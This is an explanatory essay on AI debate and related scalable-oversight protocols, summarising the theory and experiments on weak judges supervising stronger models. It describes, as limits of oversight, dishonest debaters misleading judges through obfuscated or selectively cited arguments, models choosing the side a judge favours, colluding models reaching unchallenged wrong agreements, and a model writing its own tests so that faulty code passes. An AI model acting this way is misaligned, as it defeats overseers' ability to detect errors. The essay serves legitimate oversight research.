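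Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false. The prover then has to find an error in the estimates. If it picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it will be right by 10 points nine times out of ten and wrong by 90 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing, and the estimator wins without finding the false sub-claim.

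A dishonest estimator could try the same trick on a true claim. If the claim depends on 100 true steps, the estimator can reject it while giving each step a 99% chance of being true. Each figure is off by only one point, so the honest prover can show almost no error in any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Roughly, this means that if each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) is a fairly small number. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

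An honest prover also has to know whether each sub-claim it uses is true. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim, even if it is true. For a supervisor, rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could rule out a lot of good work. A mathematical proof, for example, usually fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

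The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. When q is ten, that factor is about a billion. The proof is subtle enough that the original version contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the co-authors corrected in 2026.

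### A guarantee for every question

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The other can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Eventually a person checks the last remaining claim.

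Suppose an AI system claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be flawed or misreported, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the system lists only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and a random check would probably miss it. The second debater can therefore reject the argument based on 50 papers without reading any of them.

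Wikipedia editors face a similar question when they discuss due weight, which also depends on what most of the literature supports. An editor who suspects that a long list of citations is misleading could use the same reasoning. If someone cites the list to show that a large majority of sources support a view, checking a few sources at random will probably expose a false claim, but if the claimed majority is narrow, somebody has to read almost all of them.

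If the first debater's original claim is false, one run of the protocol catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. In the tree with ten branches at each of six levels, an argument that needs every sub-claim to be true has a ρ of 10, so the guaranteed chance is only one in a million. If ρ is 4 at every level, the guaranteed chance rises to one in 4,096. At that rate, it would still take about 12,000 debates to catch the false claim with 95% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

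This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The second debater only has to know how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim, not which sub-claims are false.

Both guarantees assume that the person at the end judges correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, proves that on some problems a few bad verdicts during training cause several times as many wrong answers, and more training does not necessarily bring the error rate down to the judge's own. The proof concerns the worst cases, so typical ones may be milder. Still, designers have a strong reason to prefer debates that end in something easy to check.

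### When the judge sees everything but is less able

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) was the first broad test of a capability gap between debaters and judge. In six of its nine tasks, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and that model and three weaker ones judged.

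Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all the tasks. But consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The more important comparison was with a judge that answered alone. On the text-only tasks with no article hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after judging a debate than alone, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was less accurate after a debate, and so was Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

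The researchers also looked at cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In debates, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected some correct ones. This is some evidence that an opponent helps, but the models are now old, and they had all been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars.

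*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) found clearer benefits with newer models. It tested debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" that developers could use to train a model. A proposer solved a problem and defended its solution, while a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. Debate was compared with consultancy, which had no critic. The proposer still defended its own answer in consultancy, which made the comparison fairer than in the 2024 study.

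The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well just by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself:

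| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
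| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, so this advantage wasn't enough by itself.

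In the three pairs that improved, judges approved bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more good ones. This matters for training because a model rewarded for a bad answer learns to give more like it. But there were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the study can't show which condition matters more. It also did not train any models on the labels.

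These judges scored within three points of the critic, so they seem to have gained little beyond the critic's ability. The exchange was useful, but it was closer to a good peer review than to the contest Irving and colleagues imagined. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither was trained to win, so the results do not show what would happen if a debater had learned to build obfuscated arguments.

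### What the theory leaves to procedure

The theorems describe ideal debaters and a judge who is always right about the last claim. They cover few of the ordinary rules that anyone running a debate has to choose, such as what counts as evidence and who speaks first.

**Evidence.** Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The judge eventually has to see something that a debater could not have faked. In their only experiment with AI systems, that evidence was part of a picture. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they took turns revealing. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. For a question about history or medicine,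 the equivalent of a pixel might be a passage from a source, and somebody has to decide which sources to accept.

In the pixel game, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it went second and 87.4% when it went first. Designers can remove the advantage of going second by having both sides speak at once, or by holding each debate twice with the order reversed. The 2024 study of weak judges found no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking at once. But its judges often favoured an answer because of its position on the page, so it makes sense to randomise the position.

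The liar in the pixel game had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, and the honest debater's success rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in human debates, where dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, they suggested saving a copy of the debater when it made each statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant.

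Holding debaters to their answers is a problem if they discover that they are wrong. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to answer, but only if it can defend that position, since otherwise both sides could claim that every question is too hard. The November 2026 theory also includes problems that debaters can learn to answer if they cooperate but not if they oppose each other.

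**Length.** Irving and colleagues wanted short statements, partly because a long text gives a capable system more room to manipulate the judge. They suggested asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since a debate has failed if that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end. Extra rounds added little in either experiment on capability gaps. Elasky and colleagues found that judges reached the same verdict without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. But one good objection was often enough in those tasks, whereas a three-round limit would end the debate about prime numbers with 125,000 numbers still in dispute.

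Small changes to the judge's instructions can have large effects. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair a simpler judging prompt, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge did better after consultancy. Human judges need suitable instructions too, and not everyone makes a good judge. Barnes and Christiano got such poor verdicts from workers recruited online that they began screening them with a test of attention and critical reasoning.

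The judge also has to know what to do when a debater makes one strong point and one that turns out to be false. In the original proposal, the debater should lose for the false point, because otherwise the debaters would have to argue about every branch of the tree. The closer of a Wikipedia discussion would normally set the bad argument aside and weigh the rest. Irving and colleagues thought that human judges might find their rule unintuitive and so need explicit instructions. For conclusions that rest on several pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

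## Does requiring sources help the judge?

Some debate experiments use a rule much like Wikipedia's verifiability policy. The debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, and can show the judge passages that software has confirmed are genuine. These passages help judges considerably. But outside such experiments, a debater can cite a genuine passage that does not support its claim, or a sound study that most other studies contradict. Some questions also have no published answer to cite.

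### Quotations from a hidden story

In the 2023 study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debates beat human consultancies on questions about science fiction stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The screen highlighted these quotes in yellow so that the judge knew they were genuine. No separate group of judges answered unaided, but judges gave their own estimates before each debate began. They were practically guessing in 91% of debates, where they put the chance of either answer being right at between 45% and 55%.

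Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story with AI debaters, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which argued for three rounds. A program searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified only if it matched the text. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. They also tested judges who saw just the question and the two possible answers:

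| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself, so debate closed more than half of the gap. Current models are much better debaters and judges than these, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments still help us work out what the quotations contributed.

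### How much the quotations contributed

Consultants could also quote from the story, so quoting alone cannot explain why debate did better than consultancy. On average, human consultants in the 2023 study revealed 5.8% of the story and pairs of human debaters revealed 3.5%, yet judges were right more often after the debates.

The difference seems to come from which passages the judge saw. Khan and colleagues read every case that a human judge got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that fitted their answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. The judge could not tell whether the consultant had hidden contrary evidence or there wasn't any. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

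Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of quotations directly, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In separate versions, the debaters could only argue, only quote, or do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone. The same order held for consultancy. A debater with the wrong answer can lie in its own words but not in a verified quotation, so its explanations partly offset the benefit of the quotations.

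That result comes from a single model acting as judge, and nobody ran the same test with people, so it is unknown how much of the human judges' 28-point gain came from quotations. However, 81% of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they mostly relied on quotations.

Quotations also have to be well chosen. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had picked its quotations badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that were marked as unverified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used the same labels and instruction not to trust unverified text. Deleting a quotation that fails the check would probably be safer than showing it to the judge with a warning.

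Sourcing is unusually easy when the question is about a hidden story, because nobody has to ask whether the story is reliable or whether other stories disagree with it. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence, since otherwise a debater could invent a different plot. They leave open whether the approach would work for a scientific question, where debaters would have to draw on a whole literature.

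### Debates that cite real sources

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* came closer to that situation. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued about disputed COVID-19 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The researchers chose the debate judges from among the people who had already judged consultancies, partly for the quality of their reasoning, so some of the ten-point difference in final accuracy may come from better judges.

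The debaters cited web sources, but under much looser rules than in the story experiments. The researchers collected search results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts, so debaters were partly citing text written by a model. Judges could not open the sources. The researchers also deliberately supplied misinformation so that the debater with the false claim would have something to cite. They did not run a version without citations, so the experiment cannot show whether citing sources helped.

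Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources would have excluded much of the misinformation and made the judges' task easier. But the researchers could separate factual sources from misleading ones because they already knew which claims were true. A supervisor who does not know the answer has to judge sources by other signs, such as whether a publisher corrects its mistakes.

In *Debating Truth* (2025), two models debated a claim using evidence retrieved for them, and a third model, the moderator, gave the verdict. Replacing the debaters with different models barely changed accuracy, which ranged from 71.8% to 72.8%. Perhaps the evidence matters more than the debaters' skill. But all three models were small, so we can infer little from the comparison about what a much stronger debater could do with the same evidence.

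### Four tests of a citation

When debaters can cite anything, a citation has to pass four tests before a judge should rely on it:

| Test | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | An invented journal article | Look it up |
| It says this | A quotation that covers only half of the claim | Compare the claim with the passage |
| It is reliable | A website that never corrects its mistakes | Examine the publisher's record |
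| It is representative | One favourable trial out of twenty | Compare it with the rest of the literature |

Checking whether sources exist can mostly be automated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined more than 53,000 web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited in 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed. With a tool for checking links, three models reduced the share of dead links in their answers to below 1%. By contrast, 21 models without a search tool scored close to zero at naming the correct legal authority in *LegalCiteBench* (2026). A debater that has to cite sources therefore needs something to search.

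Models have more trouble finding a passage that fully supports what they say. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The rate of full support was 75.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. Most of the remaining claims were partly supported. For example, a model might claim that doctors should offer a drug to diabetic patients over 40 and quote a sentence that recommends the drug but does not mention age.

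The guideline sections usually contained enough evidence for Claude Opus 5's claims, but the model had not quoted enough of it. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. In a debate, an opponent could object that a quotation leaves part of a claim unsupported, and the first debater could then supply the rest. The program used by Khan and colleagues would have passed nearly all of the model's original quotations, because it only checked that the words appeared in the text.

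Errors also build up when AI agents pass information to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts taken directly from a document had lost important context, but 70.8% of the sentences in the notes that another agent wrote from the search results were unfaithful to those results or badly cited. These rates are approximate, since the automatic method used to assess the sentences agreed exactly with human reviewers on only 76% of a sample of 50. One of two changes that improved the final report's citations was giving the agent that wrote it the original extracts instead of the notes. A debater should likewise quote the source itself, not another model's summary.

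Researchers have measured the reliability of sources much less. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, no benchmark yet covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Debates could use something like Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources, with people rating the likely sources before they know which side a rating will help.

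### Misleading by selection

A debater can cite sources that exist, support its claims and are reliable, and still mislead the judge. Suppose researchers have published twenty equally good trials of whether a food supplement prevents migraines. Two found fewer migraines among people who took it, and eighteen found no difference. The debater cites the two favourable trials, quotes their conclusions accurately and points out that both appeared in respected medical journals. The judge can confirm all of this, and comes away believing that the supplement works.

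Wikipedia's answer to selective citation is its due-weight rule. Under that rule, a debater would have to say how its sources compare with the rest of the literature, for instance by admitting that they are two trials out of twenty, or by citing a review that covers all twenty. If the debater left this out, the opponent could cite the review, and the judge could count the omission against the debater.

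However, due weight measures how prominent a view is, and the judge wants to know whether it is true. If the two favourable trials had been large and careful and the other eighteen small and careless, the two would deserve more trust. An encyclopedia might have to wait for a new review that supports this conclusion. AI debaters should be free to argue that a minority of sources is right, as long as they tell the judge it is a minority.

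A judge who sees evidence from both sides may still ignore one side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges 150 claims for which a fact-checking dataset listed both supporting and opposing evidence. The instructions described a "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of when to use it. Even so, a panel of three models declared the claim simply supported or refuted in 18.7% of cases, and four newer models judging alone did so in 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with 96% confidence.

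When Xu asked separately whether the evidence conflicted, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Asking a judge this question before asking for a verdict may therefore help, but judges who broke the question into parts also began to report conflict where the evidence all pointed one way. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the true error rates could be somewhat different.

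### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, proposes a stricter use of evidence. A person questions a single model about a claim. However convincing an answer sounds, it counts in the claim's favour only if it passes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to make a wrong acceptance unlikely, say less than 5%. The person also rejects the claim if they reach a fixed number of rounds first.

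One suitable check applies to the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a model claims that A times B equals C. Repeating the multiplication would be slow, so the person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time. The chance that it passes five tests, each with a new random column, is at most 1 in 32, however persuasive the model is.

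Random checks are less useful when a false claim may contain only one error. Another example in the proposal is a conference schedule claimed to have no conflicts. If the schedule breaks just one of its 100 requirements, a single random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Finding it with 95% probability would take 299 independent random checks, whereas checking every requirement would take 100.

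More checks also mean more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly is 98% in each round, counting only rounds where both happen. A true claim then has at least a 90% chance of surviving five rounds, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 67% for twenty. Designers have to choose a number of checks that keeps the risks of accepting false claims and rejecting true ones acceptably low, and for some tasks no such number exists.

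Checking citations at random would work for the first two tests of a citation. If a debater cites 50 sources and has invented or misrepresented at least ten of them, checking 14 at random will catch at least one of those more than 95% of the time. Random checks would not reveal misleading selection, because the sources the debater left out are not on the list the judge samples from. To detect that, the judge would need a list that neither debater had chosen, such as every trial of the supplement in a public register.

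So far the proposal has been tried only with models in both roles. On two sets of very difficult questions, answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The simulations do not show how reliably a tired or inexpert person would carry out the checks.

### Claims that nobody has published

Wikipedia's ban on original research works for an encyclopedia but would be too strict for supervising AI systems. When a system writes a new program, proves a new theorem or proposes a new drug, the ban would exclude the result whether or not it was right. Supervisors also need the most help with this kind of work, since they can often look up published answers themselves.

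The ban would even stop debaters from combining published findings. If one paper shows that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another shows that patients with some disease have too much of that enzyme, Wikipedia's editors aren't allowed to suggest that the drug could help those patients. An AI debater should be, but it should keep the two quoted findings separate from its own inference, so that the judge knows which claims come from the sources and the opponent knows which inference to attack.

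New work needs some other kind of evidence that a judge can check. In mathematics this can be a proof written for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Neither the judge nor the opponent then has to look for a bad step, which removes the problem of obfuscated arguments for that proof. But the theorem proved may still not be the one the judge asked about. For example, a model asked to prove that a program sorts lists correctly might prove only that the output is always in order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that theorem. Two debaters could usefully argue about a gap like this, because the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof.

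When a debate is about software, the judge can run tests. An opponent who thinks a program is faulty can supply an input on which it fails, and one failure that the judge can reproduce is enough to prove the fault. A program that passes every test may still be wrong, especially if the model that wrote it also chose the tests. The opponent or the supervisor should therefore write the tests and keep them where that model cannot edit them.

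A debater who relies on a calculation can share the data and code for others to rerun. This exposes invented figures and arithmetic mistakes, but not selective reporting. If the debater picked the most surprising of hundreds of statistics, anyone who reruns the code will get the same number. The debater would also have to disclose every analysis it tried, much as due weight would make it mention the other eighteen trials, and the opponent would need the data to try analyses of its own.

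Some claims can't be checked quickly. If two models disagree about what a new tax would do to employment over ten years, the judge has no proof to verify and no test to run, and the outcome will arrive too late to help. The debaters can cite what happened after similar taxes, but they have to argue about whether those cases are similar enough. The judge would then rely heavily on the debaters' own words, and Khan and colleagues found that judges did worst when they had nothing else to rely on.

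## Should AI debaters be allowed to concede?

A judge who has little to rely on except the debaters' words would benefit if the debaters believed what they said. In most debate experiments they might not, because each debater has to defend one answer to the end. Wikipedia, by contrast, expects its editors to concede when they have lost a point. Marta dropped the word "destroyed", and Colin stopped treating one paper as equal to two reviews and a textbook. Both concessions improved the article.

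When researchers let AI debaters concede, weak judges were right more often than after an ordinary debate. But the debaters frequently talked each other into the wrong answer, and the judge almost never objected.

### Defending an answer to the end

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, illustrates the problem with fixed sides. In one example, a puzzle asks for a way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the debate is about which intermediate result is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 defends 3/7. GPT-4o defends 6, which is 3 + 3, but it cannot get from 6 to 24 and offers 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. By the fourth round, GPT-4o has admitted that Claude's solution is valid, but it keeps arguing for 6 because the rules require it to.

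The judge answered this question correctly by counting the numbers in each expression. It could not have used this method on a hard chemistry question, where a debater that has run out of good arguments can still sound convincing.

Some experiments discouraged concessions. Khan and colleagues used a model to pick out useful criticisms of a debater's argument. The model's instructions listed accidentally supporting the other side as one of the faults a good criticism would point out. On a Wikipedia talk page, though, admitting that an opponent is right about something is good behaviour.

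### How disagreement resolution works

Jiang and colleagues call their alternative disagreement resolution and base it on human mediation. Both models try to find the correct answer, and either may change its mind:

1. Each model answers the question separately and gives its reasons in four or five steps.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasons. It lists every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
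3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasons and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model judges. It sees both final answers and the reasons for them, and it may reject an answer that both models support.

The aim is to find the crux of the disagreement. If two models recommend different doses of a drug because one assumed an adult patient and the other a child, the patient's age is the crux, and they can stop arguing about the drug. The instructions require finding every conflict, though, so the experiment does not show whether singling out one crux helps.

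The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They took multiple-choice questions from three very difficult tests (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and kept the 620 on which the two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer. In another comparison, the two models advised the judge without seeing each other's arguments. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

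| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, pair and judge. Debate did very badly, considering that one of the two answers was always right and a judge could have scored about 50% by tossing a coin.

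### Who decided the answer?

The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every test. When they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so the debaters in effect decided the outcome.

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the judge's accuracy. Leaving out the rare cases in which the judge rejects an agreed answer, it is:

accuracy = P(both models end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

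Suppose the models agree on the right answer 62% of the time, agree on the wrong answer (an agreement trap) 35% of the time, and stay divided 3% of the time. A judge who accepts every agreement has an accuracy of 0.62 + 0.03q, where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the models stay divided. Guessing (q = 0.5) gives 63.5%, and always picking the right side (q = 1) gives only 65%. To do much better, the judge would have to reject wrong agreements, which these judges were far too weak to do.

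A supervisor could also have skipped the discussion and always followed the better model in each pair. That would have been right 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution. Claude outperformed GPT-4o on all three tests, and Kimi outperformed GLM on all three. GLM and Kimi gained a little from discussion, but GPT-4o and Claude together did worse than Claude alone.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because a supervisor may not know which model is better. The researchers also ran a version in which they dropped questions at random until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that following either model would score about 50%. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%, so disagreement resolution moved the models towards the right answers overall. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which GPT-4o and Claude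 finished at 34% to 36%, worse than choosing between their first answers at random.

A concession is only useful evidence if a model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report allow a rough check of this, turn by turn:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
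| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it had been right or wrong, so its concessions gave the judge no evidence about which answer was correct, whereas Kimi's gave some. This probably explains much of the difference between the two pairs, and it suggests testing a model this way before letting it concede.

The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge much. The researchers counted "high" as a 75% chance of being right and measured the average squared error. A model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The models scored 0.07 to 0.14 on turns that ended on the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 on turns that ended on the wrong one, so they often said "high" when they were wrong.

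This also limits the paper's main theorem, which says that disagreement resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees that both models end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the larger of their average squared errors. This bound is better than a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625. The four models' average squared errors, taken over all their turns, were between 0.24 and 0.27.

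Stronger judges did better with debate than with disagreement resolution. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they did unaided. Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points more than debate did, but the other two ranks did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. A judge that can follow the arguments does worse when the debaters settle the matter first. All these models are now old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current ones.

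The researchers assume that the models broadly follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would do similar damage to debate and disagreement resolution, but this seems doubtful. In a debate, the honest model has to keep objecting, so the judge at least hears the objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to persuade the other model, and then nobody objects. If the two models were colluding, even that persuasion would be unnecessary.

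### Letting debaters choose a side

A less drastic change would let a debater choose its side at the start but not switch later. This avoids making a model defend an answer it would never have given, but the model may choose whichever side the judge is likely to favor.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 moral and political questions to test whether models would argue against their own views to match a judge's. They first asked four models for their views repeatedly, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. For a model that had put duty above revenge, for instance, the judge was a vindictive person. The models frequently switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched when they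 knew nothing about the judge.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own earlier view, which mildly supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the model's own view, it rated the ones against that view as clearer and more relevant. So a judge should not expect an insincere argument to look worse. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers and the only judge was a model that mostly picked the same side of a question whoever was arguing. The results still give designers a reason to have debaters choose sides before they learn anything about the judge.

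### Two advocates for a settled question

Assigning sides also creates the false balance that Wikipedia's neutrality policy forbids. If the question is whether vaccines cause autism, one debater has to argue that they do, and the judge reads two cases of equal length by equally able advocates. Presenting the answers as equals is reasonable in an experiment designed so that each is right half the time, but not when a supervisor is checking a good model's everyday work, because most of the model's answers will be right.

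Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. An opponent who must always object will object to all 950. If the judge wrongly accepts one in ten of those objections, 95 right answers are rejected, more than the 50 wrong answers the debates were meant to catch. Suppose instead that the opponent may concede, and objects to only a tenth of the right answers. The judge then rejects about 10 right answers. But if the opponent also concedes 30% of the wrong answers, 15 wrong answers reach the judge with nobody arguing against them.

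Whether debaters should be allowed to concede depends on which mistake does more harm. In training, wrongly approving an answer usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, which favours an opponent who objects too often. The supervisor could reduce the false balance by telling the judge that the opponent was required to object, so that the judge doesn't treat the existence of an objection as evidence against the answer.

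### Friendly and hostile debaters

Wikipedia asks editors to be civil as well as flexible. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) comes closest to testing a similar rule for AI systems. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. On each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to look for common ground and concede readily, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position and not agree just to be agreeable, or no instruction about tone.

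The instructions had a large effect on what the models said but hardly changed their answers to the survey questions. Depending on the group, the models strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last survey answer was the same as its first.

Qian also secretly told one model to oppose whatever the other had just said. Strong agreement in the other model's next reply fell from 50% to 6%. But the other model changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

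This is only a partial test of civility. "Hostile" meant critical, and nobody told the models to be rude or to question each other's motives. The models also agreed most of the time even when not told to be friendly, so there was often little to resolve. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on 126 science questions with known answers, telling one of the two models either to flatter the other and seek agreement or to state its disagreements plainly. With disagreement resolution, the models answered 84 to 86 questions correctly under either instruction.

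A rule against personal remarks would therefore probably do little harm to AI debates, but also little good, because models seldom make such remarks. An instruction to be agreeable is riskier because it makes models express more agreement without changing their answers, and a judge may treat that agreement as evidence.

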